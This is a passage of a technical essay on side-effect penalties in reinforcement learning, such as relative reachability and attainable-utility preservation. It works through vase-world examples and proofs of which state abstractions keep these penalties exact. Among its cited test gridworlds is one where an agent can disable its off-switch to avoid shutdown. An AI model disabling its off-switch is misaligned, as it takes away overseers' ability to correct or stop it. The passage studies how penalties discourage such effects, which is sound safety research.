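An agent under the ground score has a strong reason to spare the first vase and almost none to spare the last. If the vases are interchangeable, weighting the groups equally seems closer to what a designer would want, even though it reproduces the ground score poorly. But a reward that counts vases already ignores which ones are intact, and that is the difference that matters most if one of them is an heirloom.

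### One target is too few

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether counting many targets helps in a gridworld called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right.

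An experiment compared relative reachability with plain unreachability, 1 − R(s;s'), which considers only the baseline state s'. Each penalty was tested at eight strengths between 0.1 and 300, and the best result was kept. Performance ranges from 0, for the route through the corner, to 1, for the safe route. Averaged over 20 random seeds, plain unreachability scored 0, the same as no penalty, while relative reachability scored near the optimum. Both results held for all three baselines.

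Even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, so plain unreachability is 1 in both cases, and changing the penalty strength cannot distinguish them. Relative reachability also counts the other box positions, most of which remain reachable only after the push to the right.

A better-chosen group of states would also solve this problem as a single target. Suppose the target is every state in which the box is in its original position, wherever the agent stands. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can reach the target again by pushing the box back, so undiscounted unreachability is 0 for this safe push and 1 for pushing the box into the corner. But a single group such as "all vases intact" would give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so a score needs several well-chosen targets. The attainable-utility penalty performed as well as relative reachability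 in Box, so the experiment does not show that the targets have to be states.

### Should a score count states at all?

A designer who counts individual states can still give them unequal weights. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a system could learn these weights from human feedback.

Such weights are flexible, but they can be hard to interpret. In the ten-vase world, weights can be chosen so that every break gets the same penalty. Breaking the last intact vase makes only one state unreachable, the one in which that vase alone is intact, so each of these ten states needs the same positive weight. Breaking the same vase earlier also makes states unreachable in which it is intact along with others, so those must have weight 0. All the weight that affects the penalty then falls on states with nine broken vases, which no person would name as the valuable ones. Groups express the same preference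 more naturally. If the set of all states in which a given vase is intact counts as one target, each break makes one of the ten targets unreachable.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, starts from goals instead of states. He hopes that an agent that can still pursue random auxiliary goals can also still pursue the correct one. In his example of a factory robot, spilling paint matters because it interferes with the many objectives that involve a clean floor. On this view, an action has a large impact if it changes what agents can achieve, and how much the world state changes is a poor guide to that. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would greatly change the state of the universe without affecting anyone's plans.

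The vase world shows how counting states can go wrong in this way. Suppose the agent can also leave a permanent fleck of paint on a wall. Doing so makes six of the now twelve states unreachable, so the fleck gets the same undiscounted score as the broken vase, 0.5. The score also depends on how detailed the state description is. Without the fleck, if the description records whether an intact vase is green or blue, and the agent can repaint it at will, there are six intact states and three broken ones. Breaking the vase now scores 6/9 instead of 3/6, although the loss is the same. An auxiliary reward for an intact vase gives a penalty of 9 for breaking it in all of these worlds.

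A defender of reachability can answer the second objection by counting reachability for groups of states. If "intact" is the only label, the map that drops the vase's colour is a bisimulation, so the reachability of "intact" is the same with or without colour in the description. Weights can deal with the fleck of paint. Goals have the same problem if the designer draws them at random, because a random reward over a detailed description will usually assign different values to green and blue vases. In a realistic world, most of the reward's variation might concern details such as the positions of air molecules.

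The best argument for using goals is that an agent can often make up for an irrelevant change. If an auxiliary reward counts blue pixels in the agent's camera image and part of one wall turns yellow, the agent can look at another wall, and its attainable reward hardly falls. A count of reachable states still falls by the full number of states lost. By contrast, actions that greatly increase or reduce the agent's control over its surroundings should affect many goals, including badly chosen ones. How reliably this works depends on the environment and the goals, and Turner presents it as a hope. Reachability can have the same benefit if states that differ only in the wall's colour are grouped together, but then someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

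The two positions are formally close, because reaching a group is itself a goal with a reward of 1 on first arrival. Every group score is therefore one of the scores that compare attainable values. General rewards can also express things that reachability leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a state that the agent can reach in one step, but only by incurring a large negative reward. Discounted reachability includes the step but not the negative reward, and they suggest adding a term for it.

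## Which merges keep attainable-utility penalties exact?

Each term of the attainable-utility penalty compares the Q\* of an action with that of the no-op for one auxiliary reward, so the theory for a single reward applies to each term separately. The number of states that can share a block depends on which rewards the designer picks. Three blocks are enough for the six-state vase world when the reward is for keeping the vase intact, but a single random reward gives every state a different value.

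### Equal Q-values for every auxiliary reward

An abstraction is jointly Q\*-irrelevant for a set of auxiliary rewards if merged states have the same Q_i(s,a) for every reward i in the set and every action a, including the no-op. PENALTY(s,a) and SCALE(s) depend only on these Q-values, so neither differs between merged states, and looking them up by block gives exact values.

Both are also exact for planning. If an abstraction is Q\*-irrelevant for one reward, planning in the averaged model gives the ground Q\* for any choice of weights. The same argument applies to each auxiliary reward, since the blocks and averaged transitions stay the same and only the averaged reward changes. Every Q_i is therefore exact, and so are the penalty and its scale.

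The result also holds when the agent learns its Q-functions. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent updates its estimates for every auxiliary reward and for the penalised task after each step. Walsh and colleagues restate a theorem that Q-learning over blocks converges under Q\*-irrelevance, so the agent's estimate of each penalty converges too.

Suppose the auxiliary reward in the vase world is 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact. Every action is then worth 10 at D and B with the vase intact, and 0 in the three broken states. At A with the vase intact, "through" is worth only 1. The coarsest jointly Q\*-irrelevant abstraction therefore has three blocks: A intact, D and B intact, and everything broken. It is coarser than the four-block bisimulation for the vase's condition, which separates D and B. The averaged model gets some transitions wrong, but it gives the correct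 penalty of 9 for "through" at A and 0 everywhere else.

These three blocks are useless for the agent's own task because the task's Q\* differs between all three positions. Adding the task reward to the set would leave all six states separate. As with relative reachability, keeping one abstraction for the task and another for the penalty is more efficient.

### Equal values are not enough

Joint a\*-irrelevance requires merged states to share V\* and an optimal action for each auxiliary reward. It does not preserve the penalty, because the no-op is often suboptimal.

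Suppose that securing a vase gives an auxiliary reward of 1 and ends the process, and that γ = 0.9. In state s1 the vase is stable, so an agent that does nothing can still secure it one step later, and the no-op has value 0.9. In state s2 the vase is about to fall, and the no-op has value 0. Securing the vase at once has value 1 and is the best action in both states, so a\*-irrelevance allows the two states to be merged.

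| | s1 | s2 | Merged, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\* of securing the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q\* of the no-op | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Penalty for securing the vase | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The true penalties rightly differ, because at s2 the agent prevents a fall that would have happened without it, while at s1 it only acts a step early. The merged model gives 0.55 for both. More generally, if s1 has weight w, the merged penalty is 1 − 0.9w, and no choice of w makes it correct in both states.

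Averaging can also erase a penalty. Suppose an added action turns the shelf, which makes a stable vase fall and a falling vase stable. Turning the shelf is worth 0 at s1 and 0.9 at s2, so its true penalty is 0.9 in both states, and a lookup table could store that number. But in the averaged model, turning the shelf and doing nothing are both worth 0.45, so the penalty is 0. The changes in value, -0.9 at s1 and 0.9 at s2, cancel because the model averages them before taking the absolute value.

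The vase world shows the same failure. The three intact states all have a V\* of 10 for the vase reward, and the no-op is optimal in all of them, so joint a\*-irrelevance merges them. If the three states are weighted equally, "through" has a value of 7 in the intact block and a penalty of 3, but its true penalty is 9 at A and 0 at D and B.

### The version that compares states

The attainable-utility score of Krakovna and colleagues, d_AU(s;s'), averages |V_i(s') − V_i(s)| over the auxiliary rewards, so it compares states instead of actions. Joint a\*-irrelevance preserves this score because planning in the averaged model returns the ground V_i for each reward, and the score depends only on these values. If the values are looked up instead of planned, merged states don't need a shared optimal action. The score is then exact for every pair of states if and only if merged states have equal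 V_i for every i. Equal values are clearly sufficient, and they are necessary by the argument used for relative reachability, since d_AU(s1;s1) is 0 and d_AU(s1;s2) must therefore be 0 for any s2 merged with s1.

A monitor can use this to recover the penalty for actions as well, provided that it observes the ground state and knows the ground transitions. It stores V_i for each block and calculates the last step itself:

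Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_b P(s,a,b) V_i(b)

For the no-op this gives 0.9 at s1 and 0 at s2, so the penalties of 0.1 and 1 are correct again. The abstraction then reduces the computation and memory needed for the long-run values, but the monitor can no longer compute penalties from blocks alone.

### What a random reward does to the values

The auxiliary rewards so far were about vases. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues instead drew a new set for every trial by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They tested the agents in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

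- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable an off-switch.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. It received a reward of 1 for completing the task. Causing the side effect lowered its performance score by 2, but the agent did not observe this penalty. One version learned without a model, exploring at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly following its own estimates for 2,000 more. Other versions planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, using the auxiliary Q-values the first version had learned.

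Turner and colleagues take the success of as few as five random rewards as evidence that different rewards have correlated optimal values. Otherwise, one would have to draw an enormous number of rewards to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

Suppose even one reward function is drawn from a continuous distribution, meaning one with a probability density over all assignments of rewards to states. Then with probability 1 every state has a different V\*, so no two states can be merged while keeping V\* exact.

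To prove this, fix a policy π that chooses one action in each state, and let f_s(x) be the discounted number of visits to x that an agent can expect when it starts in s and follows π. A visit in step t counts γ^t. The value of the policy is then

V^π(s) = Σ_x f_s(x) r(x)

Two different starting states always have different visit counts. Every visit to x is either the start of the run or the result of a step from some state y, so

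f_s(x) = [1 if x = s, otherwise 0] + γ Σ_y f_s(y) p(x|y,π(y))

Given all the visit counts, this equation determines the term in brackets and thus the starting state. So if s1 and s2 are different, f_s1 and f_s2 must differ for at least one x.

For the policy to have the same value in both states, the reward must satisfy

Σ_x (f_s1(x) − f_s2(x)) r(x) = 0

This is a linear equation in the rewards with at least one nonzero coefficient. Its solutions form a plane with one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards, so the probability of drawing one is 0. A finite MDP has finitely many policies of this kind and finitely many pairs of states, so the probability that any of these policies has equal values in any pair is also 0. For any reward, one of these policies is optimal from every state, and V\* is its value function. So with probability 1, V\* has a different value in every state, and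 no merge preserves it.

As an example, the following rewards for the vase world might be a random draw. The values are for γ = 0.9.

| State | Reward | V\* |
|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| D, intact | 0.8 | 8.054 |
| B, intact | 0.5 | 8.06 |
| A, broken | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| D, broken | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| B, broken | 0.9 | 9 |

All six values differ, so Q\*- and a\*-irrelevance both rule out every merge. This reward favours breaking the vase, but "through" at A still has a penalty of 8.4 − 7.86 = 0.54, because the penalty counts increases in attainable value as well as decreases.

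Turner's dissertation contains a closely related result. He defines the attainable-utility distance between two states as the average difference in V\* over a continuous distribution of rewards, and shows that it is positive for any two different states, so an exact merge is impossible. He also shows that the distance can be small. With rewards between 0 and 1, two states that lead to each other in one step differ by at most 1 in V\*, because an agent in either can move to the other and collect γ times its value. By comparison, V\* can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the gridworlds. D and B in the table above are only 0.006 apart.

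### When the penalty survives

The penalty uses differences between Q-values, so it can agree in two states even when their values do not. If each auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, the immediate reward cancels, as it did earlier for deterministic transitions:

Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op) = γ Σ_x [p(x|s,a) − p(x|s,no-op)] V_i(x)

Turner also gives this form of the penalty. The right side depends on s only through the possible next states. Two states with the same transition probabilities for every action therefore have the same penalties for every set of state-based rewards, including random ones.

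For example, a doorbell might ring with probability 1/10 at each step, regardless of what happened before. Two states that differ only in whether the bell is ringing have identical successors. A random reward almost surely gives them different values, but a table can store one penalty for both.

Let D(s,a) be the list of differences p(x|s,a) − p(x|s,no-op), one for each state x. If D(s1,a) and D(s2,a) are equal, or equal with all signs reversed, then every term of the penalty is the same in both states. Otherwise, with random rewards, the penalties differ with probability 1.

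The proof resembles the one above. For a fixed choice of optimal policies, and of signs inside the absolute values, the difference between the two penalties is a linear function of the auxiliary rewards. Its coefficients are weighted sums of the visit counts f_x, where the weight of x is σ1 D(s1,a)(x) − σ2 D(s2,a)(x) and the signs σ1 and σ2 are each 1 or −1. These weights are not all 0, since the two lists differ even after a change of sign. The equation for visit counts also holds for weighted sums of them, with the weight of x in place of the term in brackets, so the coefficients can all be 0 only if the weights are. The linear function is therefore 0 with probability 0. Since there are only finitely many choices of policies and signs, the two penalties are equal with probability 0.

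In a deterministic world where the no-op changes nothing, two states can share a block only if each action either does nothing in both or swaps them, as a light switch does. Two dead ends also qualify, since every penalty there is 0. In the vase world, "around" moves the agent from A to D, from D to B and from B to A, so it swaps no pair of positions. All six states therefore have to stay separate, even though the table would hold only penalties.

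### SCALE separates the same states

This exception no longer holds when the penalty is divided by SCALE. SCALE is the sum of Q_i(s,no-op), so it includes the current state's reward, which no longer cancels.

Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 0.8 while the bell rings and 0.2 while it is silent, with γ = 0.9. In both states, the expected value of the next state is 5 after action a and 4 after the no-op.

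| | Bell ringing | Bell silent |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SCALE | 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4 | 0.2 + 3.6 = 3.8 |
| Scaled penalty | 0.205 | 0.237 |

The gap shrinks as γ approaches 1, because future reward then makes up most of SCALE. But with random rewards, the gap is almost never exactly 0.

The problem comes from this normaliser. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty of some mild action. That penalty depends only on successors, so merging leaves the ratio unchanged. In his dissertation, Turner divides by the number of auxiliary rewards, which is the same in every state. A designer could also grant each auxiliary reward on arrival in the next state, which removes the current state's reward from SCALE.

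SCALE has a practical benefit that these alternatives may lack. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to 0, so the penalty equals SCALE and the agent receives 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with λ above 1 never finished the task that way in any of their environments, whatever the random draw. Dividing by a constant number of rewards would make this threshold depend on the size of the auxiliary values.

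Even without SCALE, the doorbell merge is safe only for lookup. Suppose that in a third state, pressing the bell leads to the ringing state and the no-op leads to the silent one. These two states differ in value by 0.6, so the true penalty for pressing is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In the averaged model, both actions lead to the same block, so the penalty is 0, although the penalties inside that block are correct. If nobody can influence the bell, this error doesn't arise, and weights of 1/10 and 9/10 make the penalty exact for planning too.

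### Delayed effects need the dynamics of doing nothing

Q_i(s,no-op) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing reward i as well as possible. Using it as the baseline can hide effects that take longer than a step. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, with an auxiliary reward for staying on. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second. By their calculation, disabling it immediately therefore has a penalty of only 1, instead of the 1/(1 − γ) that a comparison with shutdown would give, which is 250 at γ = 0.996.

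Their planning agents avoid this with rollouts. They follow both the action and the no-op with further no-ops until time step nine, then compare the auxiliary values there. Rollout length did not affect the results as long as the rollout included the relevant event.

| Agent | Gridworlds where it failed |
|---|---|
| Planning, with rollouts | none |
| Learning without a model, no rollouts | Correction |
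| Planning, penalised relative to the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Planning, penalised relative to complete inaction | Offset |
| Planning, penalised only for decreases | Correction |
| Relative reachability, relative to complete inaction | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The learning agent failed only in Correction, where the effect is delayed. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the one-step comparison, so an abstraction that preserves only the one-step penalty would not be enough there.

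Joint Q\*-irrelevance does not preserve a rollout, as a conveyor-belt example shows. A vase can be off the belt, at the start of the belt, at its end, or broken. If the agent does nothing, a vase at the start moves to the end and then breaks, while a vase off the belt stays where it is. The agent can lift an unbroken vase off the belt at any time, and the action "place" puts it at the start. The auxiliary reward is again 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact, and γ = 0.9.

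When the vase is off the belt or at its start, every action is worth 10, because the agent can still save the vase on the next step. Q\*-irrelevance therefore allows these two states to share a block. When the vase is at the end of the belt, the no-op is worth only 1, so that state stays separate. The table below gives the penalty for "place", first from a one-step comparison and then from rollouts that add two more no-ops.

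| Vase before the action | One step | Rollout, ground | Rollout, averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the belt | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Start of the belt | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Placing a safe vase on the belt destroys it if the agent then does nothing. If the vase is already on the belt, it breaks in both runs by the end of the rollout. The merged model can't distinguish the two cases. With equal weights, the no-op leaves the merged block half the time, so the model mixes a vase that is safe forever with one that is about to break.

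Bisimulation for all auxiliary rewards fixes this, because its condition on transitions covers every action, including the no-op, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) sets out. Let V_i^k(s) be the expected value of V_i after k no-ops from s. V_i^0 is V_i itself, which takes one value per block because bisimulation implies Q\*-irrelevance. If V_i^k takes one value per block, then so does

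V_i^(k+1)(s) = Σ_b P(s,no-op,b) V_i^k(b)

The penalty with k further no-ops is

Σ_i |Σ_b P(s,a,b) V_i^k(b) − V_i^(k+1)(s)|

Every quantity in this formula is the same for all states in a block. The averaged model has the same P and V_i, so the rollout penalty is exact for planning as well as lookup. On the belt, bisimulation separates the two states because only one of them can move to the end of the belt under the no-op.

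Krakovna and colleagues object that a comparison at a single later step misses anything that happens afterwards. Their weighted average along the whole run avoids this. In the notation used here, it is

RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k V_i^k(s)

Under bisimulation, each V_i^k is constant on each block, so RV_i is too. In a deterministic world, RV_i(s) = (1 − γ)V_i(s) + γRV_i(I(s)), where I(s) is the state that follows the no-op. (The recursion printed in their paper also multiplies the last term by 1 − γ, which does not match the sum.) In the belt example, RV_i is 10 when the vase is off the belt and 1.9 when it is at the start of the belt, so the average also reflects the damage.

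### Planning with the penalised reward

An agent that plans with the penalty optimizes a new reward, the task reward minus the penalty. Joint Q\*-irrelevance for the task and auxiliary rewards doesn't guarantee that the agent can plan for this new reward in the merged model, even though each individual penalty is exact.

Let s1 and s2 again be the states with a stable and a falling vase, and suppose the task is to secure the vase. Two earlier states, p1 and p2, lead to s1 and s2 respectively whatever the agent does. Every action in p1 and p2 has an optimal value of 0.9 for both the task and the auxiliary reward, so Q\*-irrelevance allows p1 and p2 to be merged. But securing the vase later incurs a penalty of 0.1 after p1 and 1 after p2. With an unscaled penalty and λ = 0.5, the penalised return is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from p1 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from p2. If p1 and p2 are weighted equally,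 the merged model gives about 0.65 for both.

This can't happen if the abstraction is a bisimulation for the task reward and all auxiliary rewards. For each action, the task reward, penalty and scale are then the same at every state in a block, so the penalised reward is too. This makes the abstraction a bisimulation for the penalised reward, so solving the averaged model gives an optimal policy for that reward.

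### Future tasks

A later measure leads to similar requirements. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for remaining able to do an unknown second task after its current one. Each possible second task i is to reach some goal state, and has probability F(i). The reward counts only what a reference agent, which has done nothing since the start, could also achieve. If the agent is in s, the reference agent is in s', and they need N_i(s) and N_i(s') steps to reach goal i, the value of task i is

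V_i(s,s') = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s'))]

In a deterministic world, this is the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s'), the discounted reachabilities of the goal from the two states. The total is then exact for lookup only if merged states have equal V_i for every task with positive probability. Suppose the total depends only on blocks and φ merges s1 and s2. Replacing the pair (s1,s1) with (s1,s2) must leave the total unchanged. The replacement cannot raise any task's term, so it cannot lower one either, and V_i(s2) must be at least V_i(s1) for each of these tasks. Swapping s1 and s2 gives the reverse inequality. This is the same requirement as for d_AU, with reachabilities as the auxiliary values. Because the paper makes every state equally likely to be the goal, the requirement again rules out every merge when γ is below 1.

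Random transitions make the requirement stricter, because the distribution of arrival times matters as well as reachability. With γ = 0.9, a goal exactly two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and so does a goal that the agent reaches in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches. If the reference agent needs three steps, the values are 0.729 and 0.656. The reference agent reaches its state by a run of no-ops, so a planner also needs the merged model to have the correct no-op dynamics, as it does for rollouts.

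The paper runs the reference agent from the start because rollouts from the latest step can miss an effect. In its example, an agent has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. A rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent incurs the penalty then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. An exact merge preserves the whole score, including this flaw.

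## Can one abstraction serve a whole set of auxiliary rewards?

The attainable-utility penalty sums terms from several auxiliary rewards, and an abstraction that preserves optimal values for one reward may merge states whose values differ under another. If two states are merged only when this preserves the optimal values for every auxiliary reward, the penalty is exact for the rewards in the set. But designers also hope that the penalty protects the correct reward, which may not be in the set. Even an abstraction that is exact for two rewards can be wrong for their sum.

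### Merging only what every reward allows

Suppose φ_1, …, φ_n are abstractions for the n auxiliary rewards. Their common refinement φ puts two states in one block only if all n abstractions do. A program can simply use the list of blocks as the new abstract state:

φ(s) = (φ_1(s), …, φ_n(s))

If each φ_i is Q\*-irrelevant for its own reward, φ is jointly Q\*-irrelevant, because splitting blocks preserves Q\*-irrelevance. If each φ_i is also as coarse as possible, φ is the coarsest jointly Q\*-irrelevant abstraction, because it merges all states with equal Q_i for every i, and no jointly Q\*-irrelevant abstraction can merge any others.

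The number of blocks can multiply with each added reward. Suppose there are ten vases, with one action for breaking each, and auxiliary reward i is 1 for every step that begins with vase i intact. Two blocks are enough for any one of these rewards, but the common refinement has 2^10 = 1,024 blocks, one for each state.

A monitor can avoid this growth by keeping the abstractions separate, since the penalty is a sum and each term can have its own table:

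PENALTY(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(φ_i(s),a) − Q_i(φ_i(s),no-op)|

The ten tables have 20 blocks in total. At γ = 0.9, when the agent breaks a vase, that vase's table contributes 9 and the others contribute 0, so the sum equals the true penalty. An agent that plans for the task reward minus the penalty can't split the problem this way, because it needs a single state space to plan in.

### Keeping every feature that some task needs

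Walsh and colleagues apply the same caution to state variables, or features, in their General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm (GATA). It uses a sample of source tasks to decide which features a later target task can ignore:

1. Solve each source task.
2. Build an abstraction for each, for example a Q\*-irrelevant one.
3. Mark a feature as irrelevant to a source task if states that differ only in that feature always share a block. (The printed definition attaches this condition to relevant features, which reverses its meaning.)
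4. Keep every feature that is relevant to at least one source task.
5. Merge states of the target task that agree on all the features kept.

The first step is unnecessary for model-irrelevance if the MDP is known.

Keeping or dropping whole features is simple but often gives more blocks than the common refinement. In the six-state vase world, the coarsest Q\*-irrelevant abstraction for the vase reward has three blocks, because position matters only while the vase is intact. GATA keeps both position and the vase's condition, so it merges no states.

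This method of selecting features can also drop too much. Suppose two sensors both record whether the vase is intact. No two states differ in only one of these readings, so each sensor passes the test for irrelevance, and dropping both loses the information about the vase. Repeating the test after dropping each feature would prevent this. Walsh and colleagues call their method very simplistic.

The guarantees for the target task assume a large number of source tasks. If 5% of tasks depend on a feature, a random sample of ten tasks has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. For side effects, the auxiliary rewards would be the source tasks and the correct reward would be the target, so the guarantees depend on how well the designer's auxiliary rewards represent the correct one.

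### Two rewards and their sum

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) state that the auxiliary set does not need to contain the correct reward. Their example of a correct reward is to assemble widgets without spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers. Turner describes reward design as a series of rounds in which designers observe mistakes and correct the reward. The penalty is meant to keep the corrected reward attainable.

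A reward like the one for the factory combines several concerns, and joint Q\*-irrelevance doesn't cover combinations. Suppose two vases are about to fall, and the agent is in one of two corridors. From s1, every action leads to a room where the vases are far apart, so the agent can catch the left one or the right one. From s2, every action leads to a room where they stand together, and either action catches both. The process then ends. R1 pays 1 for catching the left vase and R2 pays 1 for catching the right one. At γ = 0.9, the optimal values are:

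| Reward | Q\* at s1, any action | Q\* at s2, any action |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R1 + R2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Joint Q\*-irrelevance for R1 and R2 allows s1 and s2 to share a block. But before discounting, the optimal value of R1 + R2 is 1 from s1 and 2 from s2, because an agent at s1 can get either reward but not both. The forced step is necessary because the two rooms themselves differ in Q\*. In the rooms, catching the right vase is worth 0 for R1 if the vases are apart and 1 if they are together.

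The ground penalty can also miss a change in the optimal value for R1 + R2. If an action leads to s1 and the no-op leads to s2, the penalty from R1 and R2 is 0, although the action halves the optimal value for their sum. The abstraction reproduces this penalty. If the designer later adds R1 + R2 to the set, the ground penalty becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the penalty computed on the old blocks is still 0.

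GATA would handle this example correctly with Q\*-irrelevance, because the distance between the vases affects Q\* in the rooms. With a\*-irrelevance it would drop that distance, because catching the left vase is optimal for R1 and worth 1 in both rooms, and the same is true of the right vase for R2.

### Refining on the whole list of rewards

Bisimulation closes the gap if it takes all the rewards into account at once. The coarsest such abstraction comes from partition refinement, the splitting procedure of Dean and Givan, with a list of rewards in place of a single one:

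1. List the rewards r_i(s,a) of each state for every auxiliary reward i and action a, and group states with identical lists.
2. For each state, add up the probabilities of moving into each current block under each action.
3. Split every block whose members differ in any of these sums.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing splits.

The result is a bisimulation for every reward in the list, because the procedure stops only when all the conditions hold. It is also the coarsest one, because the procedure never separates states that another abstraction satisfying the conditions merges. Those states have identical reward lists, so they start in the same block. As long as each current block is a union of the other abstraction's blocks, the merged states have equal probabilities of moving into each current block, so the next round keeps them together too.

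Let M be the number of possible transitions, counting each combination of state, action and next state once. The algorithm reads all M transitions in each round, and every round but the last adds at least one block, so there are at most |S| rounds. Apart from sorting, the running time is therefore at most proportional to |S| · M, plus one initial pass over the rewards. Adding rewards lengthens only that pass. Finding the coarsest jointly Q\*-irrelevant abstraction instead requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward.

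In the vase world with the task reward and the vase reward, the first step gives four groups: A and D with the vase intact, A and D with it broken, B with it intact, and B with it broken. The action "around" leads from A to D but from D to B, so the next round separates A from D in both pairs, and all six states are then distinct. If the state description also recorded whether a doorbell was ringing, at random and without effect on either reward, the procedure would reduce the twelve states to these six.

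The resulting blocks are also a bisimulation for any reward outside the list that takes one value per block for each action, because the condition on transitions doesn't depend on rewards. Q\* for such a reward is then exact for both lookup and planning. Such rewards include every sum, product or threshold of the listed rewards. In the example with falling vases, the two rooms have different reward lists, so the first step separates them, and the next round separates s1 from s2.

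Computing a bisimulation φ_i for each reward R_i and taking their common refinement works in a deterministic world, where states that share a block under every φ_i have successors that do too, but it can fail when transitions are random. Suppose a delivery from s1 contains both vases or neither, with equal probability, while a delivery from s2 contains exactly one, equally likely to be the left or the right. The agent sees the contents and either accepts the delivery or takes a replacement. Accepting gives a reward of 1 under R1 if the delivery contains the left vase and 1 under R2 if it contains the right, while the replacement gives 0.5 under each.

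R1 depends only on the left vase, which arrives half the time from either state. The bisimulation for R1 therefore merges s1 and s2, as does the bisimulation for R2. But under R1 + R2, an agent at s1 accepts a full delivery worth 2 and replaces an empty one to get 1, so it averages 1.5 before discounting. At s2 it always gets 1. Refinement on the full list of rewards separates the two states, because a full delivery never follows s2.

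Even this abstraction fails for a reward that distinguishes states within a block. If neither listed reward depends on a vase's colour, the optimal value under a correct reward for keeping the green vase may fall without any change of block. Random rewards over ground states avoid this problem, but they almost surely give every state a different reward list, so the first step merges no states.

A designer who doesn't know the rewards in advance can choose events that the rewards are likely to depend on. Vereecken and colleagues call such events outcomes and build abstractions from predictions of them. They prove that these abstractions allow optimal transfer between tasks in which some fixed plan does as well as any policy that reacts to states. The delivery example is not such a task, because the agent does better by looking at the contents before it chooses.

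### How many models still fit

The same trade-off appears when an agent learns a model of its environment. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposes judging a model by the updates it produces instead of by how closely it resembles the environment. A Bellman update for a policy π turns a function v on states into

r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,π(s)) v(s')

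Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. Adding a policy or function can only rule out models, because models that are equivalent for the larger sets are also equivalent for the smaller ones.

Linear algebra shows how fast the choice narrows. If a model p̃ already has the correct rewards, matching the update for v after action a in state s requires

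Σ_s' (p̃(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a)) v(s') = 0

This is one linear equation in the |S| transition probabilities, which must also add up to 1. Each further function that isn't a linear combination of the earlier ones removes one more degree of freedom. A model that matches all functions for all policies must have the correct transition probabilities.

Joint Q\*-irrelevance requires a match only for the optimal value functions V_1, …, V_n of the listed rewards. In the falling-vases example, V_1 and V_2 are both 1 in each room, so a model in which s1 leads to either room with equal probability gives the correct updates for both. For the sum, the rooms are worth 1 and 2, and the model predicts 1.5 instead of 1. The original test didn't include V\* for the sum. With a bisimulation for the reward list, the averaged model gives correct updates for every function that is constant on blocks. If there are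 m blocks, these include m independent functions.

According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the value equivalence principle lets models ignore aspects of the environment that are unrelated to the task. Grimm argues that the principle explains several successful systems, including MuZero, which uses a learned model to plan its moves in games. Leaving out irrelevant details helps an agent play a game, but an agent that also has to compute auxiliary penalties would need a model trained on the auxiliary values too.

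### Guarantees for a family of tasks

Instead of listing rewards, one can look for an abstraction that works for most tasks drawn from some distribution. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) studies two kinds of abstraction for agents that face one task after another. A transitive abstraction merges states using a test in which, if s1 matches s2 and s2 matches s3, then s1 matches s3. The paper shows that the best abstraction of this kind can be computed efficiently. A PAC (probably approximately correct) abstraction has a guarantee that holds with respect to the distribution of tasks. Abstractions with both properties preserve near-optimal behaviour and reduced the experience that agents needed in simple experiments. The paper also reports pathological cases in which state abstraction harms performance.

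A guarantee that an abstraction is correct for most rewards is weaker for a penalty than for an agent with one task at a time, because the penalty uses many rewards at once. Suppose merging two states is correct for 95% of rewards. If the penalty uses 30 independently drawn auxiliary rewards, the merge is correct for all of them with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%.

In *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025), the main aim is to find a small set of actions that contains a good one for every environment in a family. The paper also bounds the extra loss from merging states. Let ν be the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of any two state-action pairs in the same block. Merging then changes each Q-value by at most ν/(1 − γ), and the expected loss in performance is at most

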